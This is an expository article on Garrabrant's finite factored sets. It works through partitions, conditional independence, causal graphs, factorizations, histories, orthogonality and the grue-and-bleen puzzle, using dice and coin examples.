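# Finite factored sets: history, conditional orthogonality and the fundamental theorem

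## Variables as partitions, independence and causal graphs

A finite factored set is a finite set of possible outcomes together with a way of writing that set as a product of independent parts, called factors. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on aligning advanced AI, introduced the idea in 2021. Finite factored sets serve much the same purpose as causal graphs, which are diagrams of nodes and arrows that show which variables influence which. But someone has to choose a list of variables before drawing a causal graph, while Garrabrant's theory starts from the outcomes and includes every variable that can be defined on them.

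### Variables as partitions

When one die is thrown, the outcome set S, the set of all possible outcomes, is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. Parity is a variable on S, and it splits S into {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. Whether the number is above three is another variable, and it splits S into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. A partition is a division of a set into non-empty parts that do not overlap and together make up the whole set. In Garrabrant's theory, a variable is a partition, and its values are the parts. In MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, the edited transcript of a talk, he also describes a partition as a question about a hidden element of the set, with one part for each possible answer.

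Statisticians usually define a variable as a function that assigns a value to every outcome, and *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) returns to that definition. It is nearly equivalent to defining a variable as a partition. Any function yields a partition when the outcomes with the same value are grouped together, and only the names of the values are lost. For example, "is the number even?" and "is the number odd?" are different functions but the same partition. Garrabrant is happy to lose this difference because, as he told Daniel Filan in the June 2021 interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, there is "nothing real about the variables beyond their information content". He thought this was probably the biggest philosophical gap between his framework and that of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose theory of causal graphs he took as his model.

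A variable X is finer than a variable Y, and Y is coarser than X, when the value of X fixes the value of Y. In terms of partitions, this means that any two outcomes in the same part of X are also in the same part of Y. By this definition, every variable is both finer and coarser than itself. The face of a die is finer than its parity, since a 4, for example, is always even. Neither parity nor "above three" is finer than the other, because 2 and 4 have the same parity but only 4 is above three, while 1 and 2 are both at most three but differ in parity.

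The common refinement of several variables is the variable that records all their values at once. It is the coarsest variable that is finer than each of them. For parity and "above three" it has four parts, {1, 3}, {2}, {4, 6} and {5}:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | odd | even | odd | even | odd | even |
| Above three | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Common refinement | odd, no | even, no | odd, no | even, yes | odd, yes | even, yes |

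Faces 1 and 3 stay together in the last row, so these two variables do not pin down the face between them. (A set of variables for which each combination of values picks out exactly one outcome is, leaving aside variables with a single value, a factorization.)

The trivial partition, whose only part is S itself, is at the bottom of the order because it is coarser than every other variable. It corresponds to a question that has the same answer for every outcome, such as "is the number below seven?" The face of the die is at the top, with six parts of one outcome each. A set of six elements has 203 partitions, and the other 201 lie between these two.

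In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) writes X ≥ Y when X is finer than Y, because a finer partition corresponds to a greater ability to tell outcomes apart. He acknowledges that the reverse convention is more standard. He writes the common refinement of X and Y as X ∨ Y.

### Independence

A probability distribution P assigns each outcome a nonnegative number, and these numbers add up to 1. An event is any subset of S, and its probability is the sum of the numbers assigned to its outcomes. Each value of a variable X is a part of the partition, so it is an event. Lowercase x denotes a value of X, and P(x) denotes its probability.

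X and Y are independent when P(x and y) = P(x) P(y) for every value x of X and every value y of Y. On a fair die, parity and "above three" are dependent, because the even numbers above three are 4 and 6, with total probability 1/3, while the product is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Parity and "above four" are independent. The only even number above four is 6, with probability 1/6 = 1/2 × 1/3, and the other three combinations also satisfy the equation. But this independence depends on the die's probabilities. If 6 comes up half the time and each other face one time in ten, the probability of an even number above four is 0.5, while the product is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Finite factored sets, like causal graphs, are mainly about independence that holds for every choice of the probabilities the model leaves open.

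Conditional independence is independence within each value of a third variable. The textbook version, as Geiger and Pearl (2013), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, a paper they wrote in 1988, give it, requires P(x and y | z) = P(x | z) P(y | z) for all values with P(z) > 0. The restriction is there because P(x | z) means P(x and z) / P(z), and nobody can divide by zero. Multiplying both sides by P(z) twice removes the fractions:

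P(x and z) P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) P(z).

Garrabrant uses this form in *Finite Factored Sets*, the slides for his talk. When P(z) = 0, both sides are zero, so the equation holds without an exception for that case. When Z is the trivial partition, z is all of S and the equation reduces to ordinary independence.

In the fair die example, X (parity) and Y ("above three") are dependent. Let Z have the parts {1, 2, 4, 5}, {3} and {6}. For x = even, y = above three and z = {1, 2, 4, 5}, the left side is P({2, 4}) × P({4, 5}) = 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the right side is P({4}) × P({1, 2, 4, 5}) = 1/6 × 2/3 = 1/9. The two sides are also equal for the other combinations on this part, and on {3} and {6}, where X and Y are constant. So X and Y are independent given Z. If {3} and {6} are merged into one part, "divisible by three", then on that part the left side for the same x and y is 1/6 × 1/6 =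 1/36, but the right side is 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18. Since the equation must hold on every part, X and Y are not independent given the coarser variable.

### Causal graphs

A directed acyclic graph has a node for each variable and arrows between some of the nodes, and following the arrows never leads from a node back to itself. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, read an arrow X → Y as a direct relationship between X and Y. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. The graph requires the probability of a full set of values to equal the product of the probabilities of each node's value given its parents' values.

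In a chain, influence passes through a middle node. Geiger and Pearl's example is rain → wet pavement → slipping. Rain makes slipping more likely, so the two are dependent, but once the state of the pavement is known, whether it rained doesn't change the probability of slipping. The formula gives P(rain, wet, slip) = P(rain) P(wet | rain) P(slip | wet). Dividing by P(wet) gives P(rain, slip | wet) = P(rain | wet) P(slip | wet), so rain and slipping are conditionally independent given the state of the pavement.

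A common cause is a middle variable with arrows pointing out to the variables on either side. Garrabrant's slides use a well-known example in which the season affects both the sprinkler and the rain. Suppose there are two equally likely seasons. In summer the sprinkler runs with probability 0.8 and rain falls with probability 0.2; in winter the probabilities are swapped. Over the year each has probability 0.5, so independence would require both to happen with probability 0.25, but the actual probability is 0.16. Within each season the probability of both is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, as independence requires. Conditioning on the season therefore removes the dependence, as conditioning on the middle of a chain does.

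With a common effect, the pattern is reversed, and the causes are independent until the effect is known. Suppose rain and a broken pipe are independent, each with probability 1/2, and the pavement is wet exactly when at least one of them occurs. Learning that the pavement is wet raises the probability of rain to 2/3, and learning that the pipe has burst lowers it back to 1/2. In Geiger and Pearl's phrase, the pipe has "explained away" the wetness. Rain and the broken pipe also become dependent on each other given a later consequence of the wet pavement, such as someone slipping and breaking a leg.

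Pearl's rule of d-separation (the d is for "directional") extends this to graphs of any size. A path between two nodes can follow arrows in either direction. Given a set Z of nodes to condition on, a path is active if every node on it where two arrows meet head to head is in Z or has a descendant in Z, and every other node on it is outside Z. Otherwise Z blocks the path. Z d-separates X from Y when no path between them is active. On Garrabrant's slide, the sprinkler and the rain also share an effect, the wet pavement, which in turn makes the ground slippery. Conditioning on the season blocks both paths between sprinkler and rain. Conditioning on both the season and slipperiness opens the path through the wet pavement, because the arrows meet there and slipperiness is its descendant.

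d-separation identifies every independence that follows from the graph alone. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, written in 1989, state the theorem that Z d-separates X from Y if and only if X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that obeys the graph's formula. A single distribution may have extra independences. Averin and colleagues describe a variable X that raises Z through Y and directly lowers it by the same amount, so that X and Z are independent despite the two routes between them. Inferring a graph from data normally involves assuming that there are no such extra independences, an assumption called faithfulness.

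Under this assumption and a few others, such as the absence of hidden common causes, we can infer some of the arrows from data. A chain, the same chain reversed and a common cause all imply the same single conditional independence, so data cannot distinguish them. With a common effect, the two causes are independent but become dependent when we condition on the effect. If the data show this pattern, the arrows must point into the effect.

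### Garrabrant's complaints

In his talk, Garrabrant calls this method the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein, but he also says that it cheats. Pearl infers causes "given a collection of variables" and a distribution over them, and Garrabrant thinks much of the work is already done once the variables are given, because they contain knowledge about how the world divides up. His paper mentions a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons carefully from the wrong set of variables. He thinks it is better to start from a finite outcome set and a distribution on it, and let the reasoner find out which variables are worth having.

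The obvious way to do that is to run Pearl's method on all the variables, one for each partition. Garrabrant's other complaint is that many of these variables are functions of one another, which the method lacks tools to handle. On the die, parity is a function of the face, as are the other 201 variables. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) illustrates the problem with a chain A → B → C. Suppose A is the face, B is its parity, and C is a lamp that usually lights for even numbers. Given A, the parity B is a constant, so it is independent of everything, including the lamp. But an arrow joins B to C, and no choice of other nodes can block a path that consists of one arrow. Faithfulness therefore fails whatever the probabilities are, whereas with the two cancelling routes it failed through a coincidence of numbers.

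Garrabrant aims this criticism at the early chapters of Pearl's book *Causality*, not at the whole literature on causal graphs, for which it would be too harsh. A footnote in his paper also limits it to cases without interventional data, meaning data from experiments in which someone sets a variable by hand. Geiger and Pearl had already proposed a stricter rule in 1988 that also blocks a path at any node whose value Z determines, and this rule detects the independence of parity and lamp. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) still uses a related rule from 1990, D-separation with a capital D. Such rules start from a graph in which someone has already marked the deterministic relations. Garrabrant's point to Filan was about inferring a graph from data, where he finds that the parts of Pearl's theory that allow determinism infer much less. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues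 later argued that with deterministic relations there is in general no graph whose d-separations match the independences exactly.

Variables of this sort are common outside dice. The temperature of a gas is a function of the energies of its particles, and the position of an object in a picture is a function of the pixels. Garrabrant's interest came from decision theory. In MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), he considers an agent that picks an action by predicting its consequences. The prediction comes before the action and the consequences come after it, but the two look like the same thing, and a diagram that treats them as one has a loop. He hoped to remove the loop by treating the prediction as a coarse version of the consequences that comes earlier. In a causal graph, however, the natural arrow runs from the fine variable to its coarse version, the opposite of the order he needed.

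That post appeared on 18 May 2021 as a preamble to the theory. On the same day, MIRI (2021) announced a "major new result", which Garrabrant was to present online on 23 May. He also gave the talk that month at the Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021), a meeting between category theorists and people who work on AI safety, and MIRI published the edited transcript on 23 May. A series of posts on LessWrong followed over the summer. The details and proofs in that series also make up the September 2021 paper, *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*.

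## Ways to write a set of four outcomes as a product

Let the outcome set be S = {0, 1, 2, 3}. Each of its numbers is either small (0 or 1) or large (2 or 3), and each is either even or odd. These two variables, magnitude and parity, arrange the outcomes in a grid with one outcome in each cell:

| | even | odd |
|---|---|---|
| small | 0 | 1 |
| large | 2 | 3 |

A factorization of S is a set B of non-trivial partitions of S, called factors, such that if we choose one part from each factor, the chosen parts always have exactly one outcome in common. Here B consists of magnitude and parity, and choosing "large" and "even", for example, leaves only the outcome 2. A finite set S and one chosen factorization B of it together make up a finite factored set, written (S, B).

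MIRI's transcript of Garrabrant's talk includes an exercise, which is to find all the factorizations of this set. There are four. Two of them use a third variable, position, which separates the outer numbers 0 and 3 from the inner numbers 1 and 2. It forms a grid with magnitude:

| | outer | inner |
|---|---|---|
| small | 0 | 1 |
| large | 3 | 2 |

It also forms one with parity:

| | outer | inner |
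|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | 2 |
| odd | 3 | 1 |

The remaining factorization is the trivial one, whose only factor is the number itself, with parts {0}, {1}, {2} and {3}. Choosing a part of this factor is the same as choosing an outcome, so the condition holds.

The four factorizations have the same outcomes but different basic variables. When magnitude and parity are the factors, position is a function of both, since a number is outer if it is either small and even or large and odd. When magnitude and position are the factors, parity is a function of both. S alone does not determine which factorization to use, so a finite factored set has to include B.

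### Sets of partitions that are not factorizations

Suppose we pair magnitude with the variable "is it 3?", whose parts are {0, 1, 2} and {3}:

| | not 3 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| small | 0, 1 | |
| large | 2 | 3 |

One cell has two outcomes and another has none, and either fault alone rules out a factorization. Each can occur without the other. Magnitude alone leaves no cell empty, but each of its two cells has two outcomes. Magnitude, parity and position together never put two outcomes in the same cell, but they form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells for four outcomes, so four cells are empty. For example, no number is small, even and inner.

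*Automorphisms of decompositions* (Hannan and Harding, 2013) gives a quick test for finite sets. A set of partitions passes if no two outcomes share a cell and there are as many cells as outcomes. This is sufficient because four outcomes in different cells must fill all four cells.

The variable "is it 3?" cannot be a factor in any factorization of S, because its parts have different sizes. Each part of a factor contains one outcome for every combination of the other factors' values, so the parts must all be the same size. Harding (2016), in *Wigner's theorem for an infinite set*, proves this for pairs of partitions, and also proves the converse, that any partition into parts of equal size can be paired with another to form a factorization. If the parts are written as rows of equal length, the columns give the second partition. This answers a question from Brendan Fong at Garrabrant's talk,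 who found factorizations harder to come up with than partitions and wondered if there was a trick.

The method works for the die of the previous section. Writing its odd and even faces as two rows gives the columns {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, so parity and "which of these pairs?" form a factorization. Parity and "above three" do not form one, even though each splits the outcomes into parts of equal size, because together they give only four cells for six outcomes.

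### Disjoint unions and products

A partition presents S as a disjoint union, with its parts side by side, and a factorization presents S as a product, as when rows and columns make up a grid. Garrabrant words the two definitions so that they correspond line by line:

| | Partition of S | Factorization of S |
|---|---|---|
| It is a set of | non-empty subsets of S | non-trivial partitions of S |
| These combine into | their disjoint union | their product |
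| The natural function goes | from the disjoint union to S | from S to the product |
| This function must be | a bijection | a bijection |

A bijection is a function that matches the elements of two sets one to one, with none left over. For the partition into {0, 1} and {2, 3}, the disjoint union contains each number labelled with the subset it comes from, and the natural function removes the labels. If the subsets were {0, 1} and {1, 2, 3}, the number 1 would appear twice, so the function would not be a bijection. For the factorization into magnitude and parity, the function sends each outcome to its pair of values, such as 2 to (large, even).

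The conditions "non-empty" and "non-trivial" also serve the same purpose. Adding an empty part to a disjoint union changes nothing, like adding 0 to a sum, and adding a one-part partition to a product changes nothing, like multiplying by 1. Without these conditions, the same partition or factorization could be counted again with an empty part or a one-part partition added.

Andrew Critch, who was also in the audience, pointed out that mathematicians also regard a partition as the dual of a subset. Garrabrant agreed and explained that in his comparison, a partition consists of subsets, and its counterpart, a factorization, consists of partitions.

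We can also build a factored set by starting with any finite collection of finite, non-empty sets and taking S to be their product, as Garrabrant and colleagues did in 2024. In their definition, an outcome is a list with one entry from each set, and a "factor" is one of those sets, not a partition of S. The variable given by one entry of the list is a "background variable". It corresponds to a factor in the 2021 sense as long as it has at least two values, but the 2024 definition also allows sets with a single element.

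### The chimera function

In a factored set, we can build an outcome by combining factor values from other outcomes. In the grid of magnitude and parity, taking the magnitude of 1 and the parity of 2 gives "small, even", which is 0. Garrabrant calls this operation the chimera function, after the mythical animal made of parts of several others.

For a set C of factors and two outcomes s and t, χ_C(s, t) is the outcome that has the same value as s on every factor in C and the same value as t on every other factor. With C = {magnitude}, the two results above are

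χ_C(1, 2) = 0 and χ_C(2, 1) = 3.

The value of χ_C(1, 2) depends on the factorization. If the factors are magnitude and position, combining the magnitude of 1 (small) with the position of 2 (inner) gives 1, so χ_C(1, 2) = 1.

Several rules follow directly from the definition. Mixing an outcome with itself changes nothing, so χ_C(s, s) = s. If C contains all the factors, the result is s, and if C is empty, the result is t. When we mix the result again with a third outcome r, using the same C, r replaces everything that came from t:

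χ_C(χ_C(s, t), r) = χ_C(s, r).

For magnitude and parity, again with C = {magnitude}, let s = 1, t = 2 and r = 3. Mixing 1 with 2 gives 0, and mixing that 0 with 3 gives "small, odd", which is 1. Mixing 1 directly with 3 also gives 1.

With more than two factors, each factor's value can come from a different outcome. In the general definition, a function g assigns an outcome g(b) to each factor b in B, and χ(g) is the outcome that agrees with g(b) on every b. By Garrabrant's Theorem 1, a set B of non-trivial partitions of S is a factorization if and only if, for every function g from B to S, exactly one outcome agrees with g(b) on every b in B.

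The theorem restates the definition of a factorization using choices of outcomes instead of choices of parts, so we can prove it by showing that the two kinds of choice are equivalent. Choosing an outcome for each factor determines a part of each factor, the one containing that outcome. Every choice of parts arises this way, because every part contains at least one outcome. An outcome lies in all the chosen parts exactly when it agrees with each chosen outcome on the corresponding factor.

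Magnitude and "is it 3?" together fail the theorem's condition in both ways. No outcome is both small and equal to 3, and two outcomes, 0 and 1, are small and not equal to 3.

The same idea appears in universal algebra, the general study of sets with operations on them. *An algebraic theory of clones* (Bucciarelli and Salibra, 2020) covers it as background and refers to a textbook for details. Its "complementary factor congruences" are partitions that respect the operations and satisfy the condition in Theorem 1, and its "decomposition operator" is the chimera function with one input for each factor. The paper states that the operator determines the factors. For example, if replacing the magnitude of 1 with the magnitude of 0 leaves 1 unchanged, then 0 and 1 have the same magnitude. By checking every pair this way, we can recover the whole partition without seeing the grid.

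### Sets of prime size

The number of cells is the product of the numbers of parts in the factors. Each cell contains one outcome, so this product is also the size of S. Since each factor has at least two parts, a set of four outcomes has either two factors with two parts each or one factor with four parts. A set of prime size has only the trivial factorization, whose single factor has one part for each outcome. A set with one element has no non-trivial partitions, so its only factorization is the empty set of factors.

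This also limits the number of factors. A set of eight outcomes has at most three, since 8 = 2 × 2 × 2, while a set of ten has at most two.

In the talk, David Spivak asked whether factorizations of two sets yield a factorization of a set built from both. They do for the product, because the factors of both sets together factorize it. There is no such rule for the disjoint union. A set of four and a separate set of three, for example, make a set of seven, which has only the trivial factorization.

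The number of things an observer can tell apart could easily be prime. Garrabrant and colleagues allow for this by letting the observation be a function on a larger factored set. For example, the number of heads in two coin tosses has three possible values, but it is a function on the set of four outcomes, which has the two coins as factors.

### Counting factorizations

The factorizations of S into two factors with two parts each can be counted by placing the four outcomes in a two-by-two grid. There are 4! = 24 ways to do this. Swapping the two rows or the two columns doesn't change the partitions, and turning the rows into columns and the columns into rows doesn't change the set of factors. Each factorization therefore corresponds to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 grids, so there are 24 / 8 = 3 such factorizations. Including the trivial factorization, the total is 4.

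For six outcomes, the grid has two rows and three columns. There are 6! = 720 ways to fill it, and reordering the rows (2! ways) or the columns (3! ways) leaves the factorization unchanged. Rows and columns cannot change places, because their numbers differ. This gives 720 / (2 × 6) = 60 factorizations, or 61 with the trivial one. As a check, there are ten ways to split six outcomes into two groups of three and six ways to match the members of one group with those of the other, which also gives 60.

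Eight outcomes have two non-trivial shapes, a two-by-four grid and a two-by-two-by-two cube. The grid gives 8! / (2! × 4!) = 40,320 / 48 = 840 factorizations. In the cube, the two layers in each of the three directions can be ordered in 2! ways, and the directions can be rearranged in 3! = 6 ways, so the cube gives 40,320 / (2 × 2 × 2 × 6) = 840. Including the trivial factorization, the total is 840 + 840 + 1 = 1,681.

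Garrabrant (2021), in *The number of factorizations of an n-element set*, gives the general formula. Suppose that a factorization of n outcomes has b₁ factors with a₁ parts each, b₂ factors with a₂ parts each, and so on, where the numbers a₁, a₂, … are all different. The number of factorizations of this shape is n! divided by the product of all the terms

(aⱼ!)^bⱼ × bⱼ!

The term aⱼ! counts the ways to reorder the parts of one factor, and bⱼ! counts the ways to exchange factors of equal size. To get the total, we add up the results for all the ways to write n as a product. OEIS Wiki's *Multiplicative partitions* lists four for n = 12, which are 12, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3:

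| Size of S | Trivial | Two factors | Three factors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 60 | 0 | 61 |
| 8 | 1 | 840 | 840 | 1,681 |
| 12 | 1 | 332,640 + 3,326,400 | 9,979,200 | 13,638,241 |

The totals do not grow steadily. A set of 13 outcomes has one factorization, while a set of 14 has 8,648,641.

Garrabrant compares these totals to the Bell numbers, which count the partitions of a set. The Bell numbers are sequence 110 in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which combinatorialists use to check whether anyone has studied a sequence before. The OEIS had over 300,000 sequences but not the numbers of factorizations, so Garrabrant added them on 30 April 2021 as A338681. He told his audience that he was very confused by their absence, and that it seemed to him that nobody had really studied the concept.

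The sequence was new to the encyclopedia, but Hannan and Harding had already published formulas in 2013 that give the 60 for six outcomes and both 840s for eight. Their interest came from quantum logic, where the ways of writing a space as a product serve as propositions about a physical system. They often treat the factors as ordered, which changes the totals. For a set of four, Harding counts eight ordered pairs: the three grids in both orders, plus 1 × 4 and 4 × 1. For a set of 27, he counts 10,002,268,381,116,211,200,002.

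## The history of a variable, shown with two coins

Two coins can land in four ways: HH, HT, TH and TT, with the first coin's side written first. Let X be the side that the first coin shows, Y the side that the second coin shows, and V whether they match. X and Y form a factorization:

| | Y: heads | Y: tails |
|---|---|---|
| X: heads | HH | HT |
| X: tails | TH | TT |

V has the parts {HH, TT} and {HT, TH}, the two diagonals of the grid. Its value depends on both factors, though V is not itself a factor. The history of a variable is the set of factors that its value depends on. To make "depends on" exact, Garrabrant first defines when a set of factors generates a variable.

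### Generating a variable

A set C of factors generates a variable W when the values of the factors in C determine the value of W. {X, Y} generates V because the results of both coins determine whether they match. {X} alone does not generate V, because the coins may or may not match when the first shows heads.

In terms of partitions, C generates W when W is coarser than the common refinement of the factors in C. V is not coarser than X, since HH and HT are in the same part of X but in different parts of V. The common refinement of no factors is the trivial partition, so the empty set generates only constant variables.

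The same condition can be written with the chimera function χ_C(s, t), which takes the values of the factors in C from s and the values of the other factors from t. C generates W when W has the same value at χ_C(s, t) as at s for all outcomes s and t, so changing the factors outside C never changes W. For C = {X}, s = HH and t = TT, χ_C(s, t) is HT. The coins match in HH but not in HT, so {X} does not generate V.

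The two conditions are equivalent. If the factors in C fix W, then χ_C(s, t) has the same value of W as s, because it agrees with s on C. Conversely, suppose replacing the factors outside C never changes W, and let s and t be outcomes that agree on C. Then χ_C(s, t) is t itself, so t has the same value of W as s.

### Why there is a smallest generating set

Suppose that C and D both generate W. Then the factors that they have in common, C ∩ D, also generate W. To prove this, start with an outcome s and replace the values of all factors outside D with those of another outcome t. W does not change, because D generates it. Now replace the values of all factors outside C with those of t. W still does not change, because C generates it. The outcome now has the values of s on C ∩ D and the values of t everywhere else. In symbols, the two steps are

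χ_{C∩D}(s, t) = χ_C(χ_D(s, t), t).

For example, suppose that {X} and {Y} both generate W. Then W has the same value at HH and HT because the first coin is the same in both, and the same value at HT and TT because the second coin is the same in both. The same argument connects any two outcomes, so W is constant. This agrees with the rule, since {X} and {Y} have no factor in common.

The proof requires the outcome between the two steps to exist, which it always does in a factored set. Commenting on Garrabrant's June 2021 AI Alignment Forum post of these definitions, Chris van Merwijk suggested applying the "coarser than" test to any set of partitions, not just to sets of factors, and guessed that the rule about intersections would still hold. The coins are a counterexample. X and Y together fix V, and V fixes itself, but the intersection of {X, Y} and {V} is empty, and the empty set does not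 fix V. The proof fails because it would require an impossible outcome, such as two heads that don't match. Garrabrant replied that the broader definition would not be useful and would not carry over to variables defined on only some of the outcomes.

The set of all factors generates every variable, so each variable W has at least one generating set. Intersecting W's finitely many generating sets one after another leaves a set that still generates W and is a subset of all the others. This smallest generating set is the history of W, written h(W). MIRI's transcript of Garrabrant's talk describes it as a guessing game in which someone hides an outcome, and the values of the factors in h(W) are enough to work out W.

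With infinitely many factors, there may be no smallest set that determines a variable. Garrabrant's example, from his interview with Filan, is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones with one factor for each position. The positions from the tenth onwards determine whether the sequence contains only finitely many ones, and so do the positions from the thousandth onwards, or from any other point. No position belongs to all of these sets, so their intersection is empty, but the empty set cannot determine the answer because the answer varies between sequences. Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, extends histories to infinite families of factors by disregarding events of probability zero. In that theory, the variable has an empty history. If the positions are independent, the probability of finitely many ones is either 0 or 1 by Kolmogorov's zero-one law, so the answer is the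 same with probability 1.

### Histories of the coin variables

The history of X is {X}, because {X} generates X and the empty set does not. Likewise, h(Y) = {Y}, and in general a factor's history contains only that factor. The history of V is {X, Y}, because neither coin alone determines V. A constant has an empty history.

"Both heads", with the parts {HH} and {HT, TH, TT}, also has the history {X, Y}. If the first coin shows tails, the answer is already no, but if it shows heads, the answer depends on the second coin. A history has to be sufficient for every outcome, so, as Garrabrant explained to Filan, one must specify in advance all the factors one is going to use. Wache (2022) makes the same point in *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures* with eight figures that differ in colour, shape and fill. The value of one variable is settled if the figure is blue but depends on shape if it is orange,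 so the variable's history is colour and shape.

A set of four outcomes has 15 partitions. One is constant, X and Y each have a history of one factor, and the other 12 all have the history {X, Y}. These 12 include "both heads", the number of heads, the complete outcome and V. The history shows which factors a variable depends on, but not how the variable combines them.

If W is coarser than U, then h(W) is a subset of h(U), because any factors that fix U also fix W. The two histories can be equal. For example, whether both coins land heads is coarser than the number of heads, but each variable depends on both coins.

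The history of a joint variable is the union of the histories:

h(U ∨ W) = h(U) ∪ h(W).

The history of U ∨ W is the union of the histories of U and W. It contains both histories because U and W are each coarser than U ∨ W. The factors in those two histories determine U and W, and therefore U ∨ W, so its history contains no others. For the coins, X and V together determine the complete outcome, and the history of X ∨ V is {X} ∪ {X, Y} = {X, Y}.

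Only a constant has an empty history. When C is empty, χ_C(s, t) is t, so a variable passes the chimera test only if it has the same value on every outcome.

Garrabrant and colleagues add the rule that the history of a variable W is the union of the histories of the yes-or-no questions "does W have this value?", one for each value. This follows from the rule for joint variables, because W is the common refinement of these questions. For example, the variable W with the parts {HH, HT}, {TH} and {TT} records the second coin only if the first shows tails. The question for {HH, HT} depends on X alone, while the other two depend on both coins, so W has the history {X, Y}.

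### Orthogonality

Two variables are orthogonal when their histories have no factor in common, and entangled otherwise. Apart from pairs that include a constant, X and Y are the only orthogonal pair among the 15 variables. V is entangled with X because both depend on the first coin, and with Y because both depend on the second. If the second coin is fair, X and V are independent but still entangled.

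Garrabrant proves that U and W are orthogonal exactly when we can divide the factors into two groups, one that generates U and one that generates W. If U and W are orthogonal, h(U) can serve as one group and the remaining factors as the other. If such groups exist, each history is contained in the corresponding group, so the histories cannot overlap. If U is orthogonal to W, so is any variable coarser than U, because its history is contained in h(U). A constant is orthogonal to every variable, and only constants are orthogonal to themselves.

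Garrabrant told Filan that while developing the theory he worked with a condition weaker than orthogonality, that every value of one variable can occur with every value of the other. Orthogonal variables U and W always satisfy it, because taking the factors in h(U) from s and all the others from t combines the value of U at s with the value of W at t. X and V also satisfy it, since the first coin can land heads or tails whether or not the coins match. But they are not orthogonal, because turning over the first coin and leaving the second alone always changes both X and V.

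### The same outcomes with different factors

X and V also form a factorization of the four outcomes, because each pair of their values picks out exactly one:

| | V: match | V: differ |
|---|---|---|
| X: heads | HH | HT |
| X: tails | TT | TH |

This factorization suits a different procedure. Suppose someone tosses the first coin and rolls a die. If the die shows a six, they place the second coin with the same side up as the first. Otherwise, they place it with the opposite side up. The randomness now comes from the toss and the die, which together determine which side of the second coin is up.

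Now h(X) = {X} and h(V) = {V}, so X and V are orthogonal. But h(Y) = {X, V}, because the second coin shows heads either when the first shows heads and the coins match, or when the first shows tails and they differ. Y is therefore entangled with X, although the outcomes and the partitions are the same as before. If the first coin is turned over and V is kept fixed, the second coin must be turned over too.

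Like any set of four outcomes, this one has four factorizations. They give these histories:

| Variable | Factors X and Y | Factors X and V | Factors Y and V | Complete outcome as the only factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | X | Y, V | outcome |
| Y | Y | X, V | Y | outcome |
| V | X, Y | V | V | outcome |
| Both heads | X, Y | X, V | Y, V | outcome |
| Constant | none | none | none | none |

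Orthogonality is therefore a relation between variables in a particular factored set, so Garrabrant writes h^F(X) for the history of X in the factored set F. He described the factors to Filan as a "preferred basis", a choice of which variables are primitive and which are built up from them, and said that the letter B for a factorization stands for "basis".

### Grue and bleen

The choice of basic variables is also central to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. A thing is "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain time T, or blue and not observed before T. It is "bleen" if it is blue and observed before T, or green and not observed before T. If T is still in the future, every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue. The puzzle is why we should expect the emeralds found after T to be green, when the same evidence fits the prediction that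 they will be grue, and therefore blue.

A University of Notre Dame handout answers the objection that "grue" is an invented word by pointing out that new scientific terms are invented too. Another objection is that the definition of grue mentions a time. *Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (Broadview Press, 2011) replies that someone who took grue and bleen as basic would find green and blue peculiar. For that person, a green thing is one that is grue and observed before T, or bleen and not observed before T. According to Norton's *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, Goodman's argument depends on the perfect symmetry of these definitions, and this dependence deprives the puzzle of its novelty. Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched in our practice of making predictions.

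Garrabrant's version replaces the time of observation with a number. A symbol is either 0 or 1, and it is either green or blue. Its grueness, the variable with the values grue and bleen, depends on both:

| | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | grue | bleen |
| 1 | bleen | grue |

This is the two-coin set again, with number as X, colour as Y and grueness as V. Any two of the three variables determine the third, so the definitions alone do not make any of them special. Garrabrant and colleagues call a variable "derived from" others when it is a function of them, so colour is derived from number and grueness, just as grueness is derived from number and colour.

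Given a factorization, histories can distinguish colour from grueness. If number and colour are the factors, the history of colour is {colour} and the history of grueness is {number, colour}. Grueness is the more derived variable because its history contains all of colour's history and something else. Garrabrant uses the same relation between histories to define order in time. But someone who prefers grue and bleen can choose number and grueness as the factors, and then colour is the more derived variable. The disagreement is then about which factorization to use, and the definitions don't settle that.

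Evidence can help to settle it, because the factors stand for independent sources of randomness. Wache gives frequencies for a pair of bits that fit only one choice of two factors. If we apply them to the symbols, they are:

| | Green 0 | Blue 0 | Green 1 | Blue 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1% | 9% | 81% | 9% |
| Grueness | grue | bleen | bleen | grue |

Here 10% of the symbols are zeros and 82% are green. If number and colour were independent, 8.2% would be green zeros, but only 1% are. Grue symbols make up 10%, so if number and grueness were independent, 1% would be grue zeros, and 1% are. The other combinations of number and grueness also have the frequencies that independence requires. Number and grueness can therefore be the factors, with colour derived from them, but number and colour cannot.

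This conclusion also relies on an assumption like faithfulness. If the complete symbol were the only factor, any frequencies would be possible, and number and grueness would be independent only by coincidence. Wache rules out that model by requiring independent variables to be orthogonal. If all four symbols were equally common, any two of number, colour and grueness would be independent, and the frequencies would give no reason to choose one pair over another as the factors.

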